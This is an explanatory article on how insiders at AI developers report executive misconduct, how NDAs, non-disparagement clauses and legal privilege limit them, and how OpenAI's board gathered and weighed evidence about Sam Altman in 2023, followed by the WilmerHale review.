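# Insider information about executive conduct at AI developers: reporting channels and non-disclosure agreements

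## Who knows how an AI company's executives behave, and what stops them saying so

Insider information about executive conduct is what people inside a company know, and outsiders do not, about how its leaders behave, such as whether a chief executive tells the directors the truth or punishes employees who object. At the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, this information matters to more than just shareholders, because a few executives decide when to release technology that their own companies describe as potentially dangerous. The subject drew wide attention in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the job within days. Most of the people who had to judge that decision, from employees to regulators, knew very little about what had happened between Altman and the board, and those who knew more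 had reasons to keep quiet.

### Who sees what

The people who report directly to a chief executive have firsthand knowledge of how that executive behaves. They sit in the meetings, receive the messages and can compare what the executive told each of them. An engineer three levels down sees only fragments, such as a changed launch date or a team losing its computing budget, and learns the reasons from colleagues. This secondhand knowledge may be accurate, but the engineer cannot vouch for it.

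Directors can dismiss a chief executive but are badly placed to observe one. A typical board meets a few times a year and works from papers that management has prepared. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, took the OpenAI dispute as a sign of how much damage this gap in information can do, while warning that many details were not public. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Sam Altman, described the same gap in a 2024 interview printed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Toner called the chief executive a board's "main source of information about the company" and said that OpenAI's directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by then, did not address the Twitter claim but replied that an outside review had found that the removal did not stem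 from concerns about product safety, finances or statements to investors. Toner was a party to the dispute, so the account is best read as one side's.

Regulators, investors and the public see almost nothing beyond what the company publishes, so they depend on insiders. Schuett gives two reasons why insiders may not report misconduct: their loyalty conflicts with their values, and they fear retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm for reporting a concern. One AI company insider, quoted in *Call on AI Companies* (2025), a post by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The prospect of losing money adds to the fear. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a cause, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that dismissal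 could cost them lucrative future payouts. The senior staff who see the most of an executive's conduct probably have the most money to lose.

### How information gets out

Most reports start inside the company, with a manager, the human resources department or a hotline. According to *Call on AI Companies*, three-quarters of the people who won awards from the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had first tried to raise the matter internally, though that figure covers only people whose tips succeeded. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an employee can go to a manager, HR, the legal or compliance teams, or an anonymous "Integrity Line" run by the compliance team. Everyone who handles these reports works for the company that the accused executive may lead, and any of them can stall a report. Transformer had found a more direct conflict of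 interest in OpenAI's earlier arrangements, which sent reports through the legal team that would also have to defend the company against them.

Many employees never try their company's reporting system. The AI Whistleblower Initiative interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know, understand or trust these systems. In mid-2025, five of the six companies the group was tracking had not published their whistleblowing policies. When the group campaigned for publication, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

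An employee can also bypass management and report to the board. The best recipient is an independent director, one who is not an executive and has no material tie to management. The board may then assign the matter to a special committee, a small group of directors who oversee it on the board's behalf. Management can obstruct this channel too, because it largely controls what information reaches the board and which employees the directors meet. At OpenAI, the staff who receive a misconduct report "may" notify the board's audit committee, depending on how serious the allegation is, so they make the first decision about whether to involve the board. Schuett proposed an internal audit team that would answer to the board and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. No leading AI developer appeared to have such a team when Schuett wrote, and Schuett warned that senior managers often find informal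 ways to influence them.

When someone reports to a regulator or legislator, such as the SEC, a state attorney general or a member of Congress, the company no longer decides how the matter is handled. It has no right to veto such a report, though its contracts may deter people from making one. In July 2024 whistleblowers alleged in a letter to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff who took concerns to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which cited the Washington Post. OpenAI's 2026 policy lets staff report to outside authorities without telling the company first. The agency can still choose not to act on a report, particularly if the conduct breaks none of the laws it enforces.

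Courts can compel people to disclose information they would not volunteer. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other before trial and question witnesses under oath in transcribed depositions, a process called discovery. The opposing party receives this material first. The public sees only what the parties file openly or use at trial, and a judge may seal some of that. Someone must also have a legal claim to bring, and a settlement can end the case before witnesses testify.

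Outside assessors are a newer audience for insider information. Some review a company's safety practices from a distance, while embedded assessors have staff-like access inside the company under an agreed contract. The company can limit what assessors see when it negotiates the contract, and employees may hold back. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a 2025 paper, says staff may fear breaching confidentiality agreements by talking to a reviewer. It also says the company may be wary because a review showing that managers knew of a potential harm and did nothing could help to prove negligence in court. The paper suggests remedies including anonymous surveys and a plain explanation to staff of what their confidentiality agreements cover. A reviewer of safety procedures will still have little reason to ask whether the chief executive is honest with colleagues,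 unless the answer bears on those procedures.

The remaining channel is the press, where a journalist can publish to everyone and nobody inside the company can withdraw the story. But before a story is published, the source risks dismissal or a lawsuit, and an editor may want a second source for an event that only three people saw. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, "including media leaks", among its examples of misconduct, so a leaker may be investigated under the same policy that employees are meant to use to speak up.

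### What each agreement forbids

Several legal instruments restrict what insiders can say, and press accounts often call all of them "NDAs". They do different things.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids revealing specified confidential information, whether or not the information is critical of the company. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of a company or its people, even when the criticism is true and rests on public facts. The U.S. Congress' *Speak Out Act* (2022), which limits the use of both in sexual harassment and assault disputes, makes much the same distinction. It defines non-disclosure clauses by the disclosure of conduct or information, and non-disparagement clauses by the making of a "negative statement". A release of claims is a promise not to sue over things that have already happened. Companies often put all three into an exit agreement,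 the contract they offer to a departing employee. The employee may sign to get severance pay or to avoid losing something. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to accept non-disparagement terms to keep their vested equity, the shares or share-like units they had already earned. The Information reports that OpenAI has since dropped this policy.

Legal privilege is a rule of evidence that applies without a signed agreement. It keeps confidential communications between a lawyer and a client out of evidence unless the client waives the privilege. When a company's lawyers interview an employee on its behalf, the client is the company.

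Suppose Ruth, the head of testing at an AI company, attends a meeting where the safety team refuses to approve a new model. She later sees the slides in which the chief executive told the board that the team had approved it, and she resigns.

| Instrument | What it would stop | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| NDA | Ruth giving the slides to a reporter, or describing the meeting in even the most neutral words | Ruth saying publicly that she does not trust the chief executive, if she reveals nothing confidential |
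| Non-disparagement clause | Ruth saying publicly that she does not trust the chief executive, even if she cites only newspaper stories | Ruth talking about her old job in neutral or friendly terms |
| Release of claims | Ruth suing the company for forcing her out after she objected | Ruth speaking about what happened, or testifying in somebody else's lawsuit |
| Legal privilege | An opponent in court obtaining what Ruth told the company's lawyers when they interviewed her | The same opponent asking Ruth under oath what she saw in the meeting |

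The contracts restrict Ruth much more together than separately. With only an NDA, she could give her opinion but not her evidence. If she also signed a non-disparagement clause, she could give neither. By signing the release, she would also give up her right to bring a lawsuit that might have brought the slides out through discovery. The effect of these contracts depends heavily on their exact wording, and US law limits how far any of them can restrict what people tell government agencies.

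Attorney-client privilege matters most when a company hires lawyers to investigate its own leadership. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the main rule in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Lawyers for Upjohn, a drug company, had sent questionnaires to and interviewed 86 current and former employees about questionable payments, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Court held that the employees' communications with the lawyers were privileged. It rejected a lower court's test, which would have limited the privilege to the senior people who act on legal advice, because lawyers often need facts that only middle-level or junior employees have. The privilege did not cover the underlying facts, so the government could still question the employees itself, and it had already interviewed about 25 of them.

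Litigants sometimes read too much into that exception for facts. In a 2025 Colorado case, a former deputy sheriff relied on it to seek the notes of the county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. McGuireWoods called this a misreading in *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025). A lawyer's interview notes record communications and often the lawyer's own thinking, which a separate doctrine protects. In practice, an outsider who wants the facts behind a privileged investigation has to identify the witnesses and question them directly.

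### When the law protects the speaker

A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of its subject, its recipient and the whistleblower's reasonable belief that it is true. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study of how the state might regulate advanced AI, says that whistleblowers usually must report on an appropriate topic and follow the established reporting route to be protected. An employee who writes to a regulator about a suspected securities fraud might meet both conditions, but might get no protection for posting the same facts on social media.

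The condition about topics excludes much of what colleagues find most troubling in a leader. Suppose a chief executive promises the same job to two deputies, tells each that the other is plotting, then denies both conversations. That is dishonest and may wreck a management team, but it is probably not illegal. Lying generally breaks the law only in particular settings, such as under oath or in statements to investors. Misleading a board can breach the duty of loyalty an executive owes the company, and California's attorney general accepts reports about breaches of fiduciary responsibility. But an employee who has seen one misleading slide may struggle to tell a breach from an optimistic summary.

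Company policies tend to follow the law here. OpenAI excludes "purely interpersonal issues" from its definition of misconduct unless they involve a breach of law or policy. This limit has some merit, because without it every office quarrel could become a whistleblowing case. But a company may also break its own published safety commitments without violating any statute, and *Call on AI Companies* argues that an employee who reports such a breach is protected only if the company has written that protection into a policy the employee can enforce in court.

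Directors can dismiss a chief executive because they no longer believe what he tells them, without finding that he broke any law. Employees who give them the evidence for that decision may have no legal protection for doing so.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's structure made this problem unusually acute. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise capital, and the nonprofit's board kept control. As OpenAI explained at the time, the returns to investors and employees had a cap, and any excess would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. (Since October 2025 a renamed nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled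 a public benefit corporation whose shares carry no such cap, as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out.)

The board that removed Altman therefore did not answer to shareholders, and most of its members had no financial stake in the outcome. They also saw little of the company firsthand. Of the four directors who made the decision, only Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked there. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre.

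On 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman would leave because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023), and it made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, who lost the board's chairmanship in the same announcement, quit the company that day. *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* (Deliso, 2024) reports that nearly all of the roughly 800 employees then signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return, and that Microsoft, a major investor, announced it had hired Altman and Brockman. OpenAI reinstated Altman four days after his removal, with a new initial board of Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep a seat. According to OpenAI, Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. In March 2024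 the board declared its full confidence in Altman and restored his seat.

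## How OpenAI's directors gathered evidence about Sam Altman in 2023

Departures earlier in the year had shrunk OpenAI's board from nine members to six by November 2023, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Three were founders (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three were independent directors (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner), so the independent directors needed a founder's vote for a majority. Sutskever joined them and wrote the document that set out the case against Altman.

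Most of what the public knows about this comes from testimony in a lawsuit Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against OpenAI and Altman. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that a jury decided in favour of OpenAI and Altman. The witnesses recalled events from about two years earlier, and they had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned, while Sutskever and Murati have since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI for researchers.

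### Sutskever's approach and the memo

Sutskever said in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because removal had not seemed feasible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman. It seemed feasible only after the departures. News reports of his later trial testimony differ on how he spent the year. Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, a Reuters story, describes him as collecting evidence for the board throughout. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes him as only thinking about his concerns. The deposition fits Bloomberg Government's account better, since he described collecting the screenshots after directors asked for them.

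Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Toner testified the directors' evidence gathering began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Toner and Sutskever had not spoken often that year. Sutskever later spoke with all three independent directors, and at some point one of them asked whether he had screenshots. He thought it was most likely D'Angelo, but he could not recall the date or the exact words, and he said the three might have asked together.

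Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he believed this at the time, had already told the directors so, and thought they should dismiss Altman. He wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board too. The directors had therefore asked for evidence from someone who had already made up his mind, and they received only the case against Altman.

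Sutskever sent the Altman memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. Altman and Brockman, the two people he was criticising, also sat on the six-member board but did not receive it. Sutskever said he had not sent it to the whole board because he was having these discussions only with the independent directors. If Altman had learned of them, he said, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." When Musk's lawyer asked what he feared would happen if the memo leaked, Sutskever described his worry as a "generalized concern".

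### Where the memo's contents came from

Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They included text messages between Altman and Brockman and a review of Altman that Murati had written. In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo section by section, asking Sutskever who had told him each thing. He usually answered that Murati had, and that he had not asked the other people involved.

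According to one passage, Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, so the claim had passed through three people before the directors read it. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it, and it was unclear whether Lightcap had seen the events himself. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman. Murati was also the source of a claim about how Brockman had left an earlier employer, the payments company Stripe. Sutskever said he did not check this with Brockman because it "didn't occur to" him.

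The memo's account of a safety review shows both the value and the weakness of this material. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board, separate from the board of directors, which reviewed new models before release. The memo alleged that Altman had misled Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed this review. Sutskever never spoke to Kwon, and he testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

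Murati, however, had checked Altman's account with Kwon. The Verge (2026) reports her testimony about what appears to be the same episode, in which she spoke with Altman, then went to Kwon and found that the two men's accounts did not match. As a precaution, she had the model go through the review anyway. This was a real check by someone with firsthand knowledge of both conversations, but the directors received it through the same person who had made the complaint, and nobody on the board seems to have asked Kwon for his own version. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer later put a different version to an expert witness at trial, in which Altman released the model without any safety review.

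Sutskever had firsthand knowledge of some of the memo's claims. He wrote that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever knew directly what Altman had said to him, but he relied on Pachocki's account of what Altman had told Pachocki.

The memo also named three staff members who could have helped test its claims. It suggested that the directors talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and listed Peter Welinder as a witness. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up with McGrew or Ryder, and to his knowledge nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder. He recalled no discussion with the other directors about interviewing any of them. He was not present for everything the independent directors did, so they may have made enquiries he never heard about.

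OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. Sutskever answered no, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He still thought secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation". He was conceding that in 2023 he had believed he knew things that he had only heard, though he was not withdrawing his accusations against Altman.

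### What Toner, McCauley and Murati saw for themselves

Besides the memo, the directors had their own experience of what management had not told them. Toner repeated under oath that she had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things". Shivon Zilis, who had also sat on the board, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of communication. Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but she and Toner agree on this point.

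Toner's longest story concerns an attempt to move D'Angelo off the board. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) prints this part of her deposition. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold a product built on AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had agreed that a conflict of interest would be too great if someone was closely involved with a company training its own rival models, which Quora was not doing. Even so, Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large. When Toner objected, Brockman gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication problems. Toner then called Altman, who agreed to raise the problem with D'Angelo first.

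Toner read those emails and took part in that call, so she is a direct witness to those events. She says she "later found out" that Altman had never tried to resolve the problem with D'Angelo, which she must have learned from someone else. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active in overseeing the company. This inference about their motive may well be right, but Altman could dispute it even if he accepted every fact in the story.

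People at a dinner asked D'Angelo about conflicts of interest in OpenAI's startup fund. He emailed questions to the board and some executives, and Toner says the replies revealed that Altman owned the fund. Altman had not told the directors, although he sat on the board as a supposedly independent member with no financial interest in OpenAI. The journalist Keach Hagey published a detailed account of the dismissal in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. According to a summary by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #12*, Altman explained that the arrangement was temporary and existed for tax reasons.

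Toner also recalled Altman suggesting a campaign donation of several hundred thousand dollars to the politician Will Hurd, whom he expected to rejoin the board. She, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, and Altman dropped the idea. Toner took the suggestion as a sign that Altman disregarded the board's independence, though he had also told directors about the plan and accepted their answer.

Overall, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, relating to Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report. McCauley's evidence supports this but says less about how she knew. A lawyer read her a list of six incidents and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision:

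- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had told the board that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had not approved them all.
- He had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without a safety review.
- He had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had falsely claimed that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board.
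- He had misreported the legal department's advice about GPT-4 Turbo.

McCauley mentioned her source only for the last claim, saying that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect". She also spoke of "buckets of concerns" and of hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. That was hearsay, since she did not work at the company. Her statement that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them was stronger evidence, because she had dealt with him herself.

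The alleged remark about Toner is probably the strongest item on the list. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled it, praised its rival Anthropic. According to Hagey's account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board. Sutskever and McCauley could check this without Murati's help, because he knew what Altman had told him and she knew whether she had ever said such a thing. But Sutskever was himself involved, since he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and had supported it at least once.

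Murati was the main direct witness to how Altman treated his executives. She testified that he told "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", pitted executives against one another and at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She had raised related complaints with him long before the board acted. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, in which she objected to constantly changing priorities and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly, writing "I don't want to find out from others."

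Yet Murati called her concerns "completely management related" and testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Sutskever, however, testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman. Both accounts could be true if Murati discussed the idea without endorsing it, but the directors were relying on her as a witness without having secured her support for their decision.

| Alleged incident | Who knew of it firsthand | How it reached the independent directors |
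|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launched without notice to the board | The directors | Toner saw it on Twitter |
| Altman did not disclose that he owned the startup fund | The directors | D'Angelo asked questions by email |
| Altman overstated the safety approvals for GPT-4 | The directors, who heard his statement | Toner found that only one of three additions had approval, by Hagey's account |
| Altman misquoted McCauley about Toner | Sutskever and McCauley, each for one half | From the two of them |
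| Altman gave Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting messages | Sutskever and Pachocki, each for one half | Sutskever's memo |
| Altman misreported legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | Murati and Kwon | Murati's screenshots, in the memo |
| Altman set executives against one another | Murati and other executives | Murati in person, and the memo |

Altman said at the trial that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest, and he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". California Insider quotes him as saying of his dismissal, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and reports that he said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". His denial concerns intent, so it could be true even if the directors were badly informed or colleagues heard contradictory things from him.

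Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, also supported OpenAI's side, but he drew attention for saying that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety. Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, notes that this contradicted Musk's own testimony, and that Achiam holds millions of dollars in OpenAI shares and has sold more than $10 million worth. Achiam's story may have damaged Musk's credibility with the jury, but it has no bearing on whether Altman misled the directors.

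### Why three reports can amount to one

A complaint repeated by several people is stronger evidence if they each learned of the problem separately, and a small calculation shows how much this matters.

Suppose Anna, a director, wants to know whether a chief executive lied to a deputy about some legal advice. Before hearing from anyone she thinks it as likely as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. Three people then tell her that he lied. Suppose that each of these reports is three times likelier if the lie happened than if it did not. If the three people each found out on their own, so that a mistake by one would not make a mistake by another any likelier, Anna can multiply:

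1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

The odds are now 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. But suppose the second and third people only heard the story from the first and believed it. They would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so their reports multiply the odds by 1:

1 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3

The odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Anna has heard the same three sentences from the same three people, but her chance of being wrong is now one in four instead of one in 28.

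The calculation also shows how much Anna could learn by calling the lawyer who gave the advice. If the lawyer independently supports the deputy's story, and that support is three times as likely when the story is true, the odds that it is true rise from 3:1 to 9:1. If the lawyer contradicts the story, and a denial is three times as likely when it is false, the odds fall back to 1:1, where they started.

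OpenAI's directors talked to Murati, heard about her experiences from Sutskever, and read about them in a memo illustrated with her screenshots. On matters that only Murati had witnessed, all three accounts came from her.

The figure of three is invented, and a screenshot can justify a much higher one. A genuine message proves what its author wrote, whoever supplies it. But the person supplying screenshots chooses which to include, and a message can look worse without the ones before and after it. To rely on the screenshots, a director would have had to see the full conversations or ask the people in them.

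The directors had a good deal of their own evidence for the board's public complaint that Altman had not been candid with them: the ChatGPT launch, the startup fund and the remark about Toner. The complaint that he lied to his executives and set them against one another was less well supported, because it depended much more on Murati. Her account may have been entirely accurate, but the directors had done little to check it, even though Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

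### Whether secrecy was justified

Sutskever had a serious reason for secrecy, because an executive who discovers that directors are collecting evidence can pressure the witnesses or lobby the directors. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, so if he had won over any one of them, the board would have split three to three. By Toner's account, Altman had already tried to get D'Angelo off the board that spring. Sutskever himself changed sides within three days of the announcement, so the majority might well have been lost if Altman had been warned.

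Hagey's account gives another reason for caution. According to it, after Murati gave Altman critical feedback, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share the feedback with the board. If so, he had already shown that he could keep a complaint from reaching the directors. The memo also had a section on the aftermath of Murati's feedback, under a heading that called it "subtle retaliation". It named Diane Yoon as present at meetings between the two, but Sutskever had not asked Yoon what happened, so some of the evidence for keeping the inquiry secret was as unchecked as the rest.

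The board kept the memo secret from Altman, so he could not respond to it. He may not have had a good answer, but people can come away from separate conversations with a lawyer with different ideas of what the lawyer said, and an accused executive is often the only person with a reason to point this out. Murati thought the board had handled this wrongly, and testified that it "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

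Secrecy does not explain most of the missing checks. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, Sutskever repeated that it had not occurred to him. He did not mention the danger of a leak. Elsewhere in the deposition, he said that the process had been rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

Some checks would have carried little risk. The safety board presumably kept records that would have shown whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through review, and Murati could have supplied the full conversations around her screenshots. Interviewing Kwon or McGrew was riskier, since either might have told Altman. The directors could have voted to suspend him first, then had outside lawyers conduct those interviews while he was on leave. A suspension would have alarmed staff and investors almost as much as his dismissal did, but it would have given the directors time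 to test their evidence before they had to defend a final decision. Altman's power to obstruct an inquiry was a good reason to keep it from him until the board voted, but a much weaker reason to dismiss him before anyone had spoken to the witnesses.

### The unexplained dismissal and the staff letter

The four directors signed the document terminating Altman's employment on 16 November 2023 and announced his removal the next day. The announcement cited a review and said the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023), but gave no examples. A second statement that Sunday said Altman's behaviour and "lack of transparency" had undermined the board's ability to supervise the company, but it didn't describe anything he had done either.

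According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati, since publishing the incidents would have pointed to her as the source. They were also counting on her support, yet they did not explain their reasons for removing Altman when they asked her to become interim chief executive. They seem to have done so later that weekend. In text messages that came out at the trial, Murati, who was by then working for Altman's return, told him early on the Monday that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive.

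Staff had to choose a side without seeing the evidence, and although they knew Altman, most knew little about the directors. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard secondhand reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Murati was best placed to tell employees that the complaints had some substance, and Toner thought she had failed to do so. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", without realising "that she was the wind". That judgement is harsh, because Murati had reason to doubt that the board could win, and she had asked it for a fuller justification but was left to defend a decision it would not explain.

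More than 750 employees signed the letter calling for Altman's return and threatened to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Brockman would lead. They complained that "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" had jeopardised the company's work, and that the board had then replaced Murati as interim chief executive against the company's interests. Murati signed first and Sutskever also signed, so the memo's main source and its author had both publicly called for Altman's return.

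The 750 signatures on the letter, from nearly the whole company, were not separate judgements about Altman's honesty. Most of the signatories had never seen him deal with the board, and they could watch their colleagues signing. They also had money at stake. In a message from that weekend, Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their OpenAI equity if they moved to Microsoft would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's shares. Employees could think that Altman had misled the directors and still sign to save the company or the value of their own shares.

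None of the witnesses who later explained why they signed said they had come to trust Altman. Sutskever said he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Heath reports that Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion at the time, but Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing them. He also recalled executives telling the directors at a meeting that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that OpenAI was not in them.

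Murati gave a similar reason, testifying that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". But she did not retract her criticisms. She said that after his return, Altman was still slow to make decisions or avoided the controversial ones, and still told people what they wanted to hear.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she expected employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She believed Altman's return was the best way to keep the company from disintegrating. Campbell left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team.

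## The WilmerHale review of Altman's removal

The directors who resigned when Altman returned did so on condition that there be an investigation into what had happened. Ronan Farrow, who reported on OpenAI for the *New Yorker* with Andrew Marantz, describes this demand in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. The investigators could question staff openly and ask Altman for his side, which the directors had not done in 2023. The inquiry ended in March 2024, when OpenAI published an announcement of about 800 words without saying whether any particular allegation was true.

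### How a special-committee inquiry works

A company's own lawyers cannot credibly investigate its chief executive, because they work for him. The board can instead appoint a special committee of directors who had no part in the events. The committee hires an outside law firm and sets the scope of its inquiry. The scope matters because lawyers asked to explain why a board fell out with an executive may never have to decide whether he lied. The firm collects documents, interviews witnesses and reports to the committee, which makes a recommendation to the full board.

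The law firm's client is the committee, acting for the company, so the company controls the findings and the privilege over the interviews. Lawyers usually warn employees of this before interviewing them. An employee who thinks the published account is wrong cannot make the firm release its notes. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, 2023) that boards favour such inquiries because legal privilege shields the problems they uncover from disclosure. He added that publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest.

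The committee can also choose whether to receive the findings in writing. Directors who join later can read a written report and compare its conclusions with its evidence. But a report can leak, an opponent in a lawsuit will try to obtain it, and if the company publishes part of it, a court may rule that the company has waived privilege over the rest. An oral briefing reduces these risks, but the company then depends on what a few people remember.

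### Who ran the inquiry

Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and retained WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Senior partners Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the work. Sahni was a former federal prosecutor who was about to become the firm's managing partner. According to OpenAI, their task was to review the events concerning Altman and Brockman's removal from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive.

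Taylor and Summers had not sat on the old board, so they had no earlier decision to defend. But Altman had helped to choose them. GeekWire describes a text thread from 21 November 2023, later an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, in which Altman discussed possible directors with Microsoft executives while he negotiated his return. He proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objected that Summers was "so mercurial", Altman replied that he would accept him, adding "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He seems more to have been accepting a compromise than choosing directors who would favor him. Even so, he had some say in who would oversee the investigation into him, which the subject of an investigation should not have.

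WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever, who had made the case against Altman. In a 2025 deposition, he told OpenAI's lawyer that he had no reason to doubt the independence of the directors Taylor and Summers, but that he had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. He also testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. His testimony slightly supports the two directors' independence, since he might have been expected to notice bias in Altman's favour, but it does not support the integrity of the investigation.

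Simon Gaugush, another lawyer whom Bloomberg Law interviewed during the inquiry, said it "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and staff. He was an outsider, and WilmerHale had not yet reported any findings. But the committee had a commercial reason to want the inquiry to end without more upheaval, because most of the staff had threatened to leave when the board removed Altman.

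### The published findings

OpenAI announced the results on 8 March 2024, three months after hiring the firm. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, their advisers and OpenAI executives. It looked at the management and governance issues people had raised with the old board, and at others it identified itself. OpenAI did not list any of these issues.

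| WilmerHale's finding, in OpenAI's summary | What readers could not learn from it |
|---|---|
| A "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board led to the events of 17 November | What, if anything, Altman had done to lose that trust |
| The board's public statement that day accurately recounted its decision and its reasons | Whether Altman had in fact been less than candid |
| The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners | Whether Altman had made false statements to the directors |
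| The directors believed they would ease internal management problems and did not expect to destabilise the company | What the management problems were |
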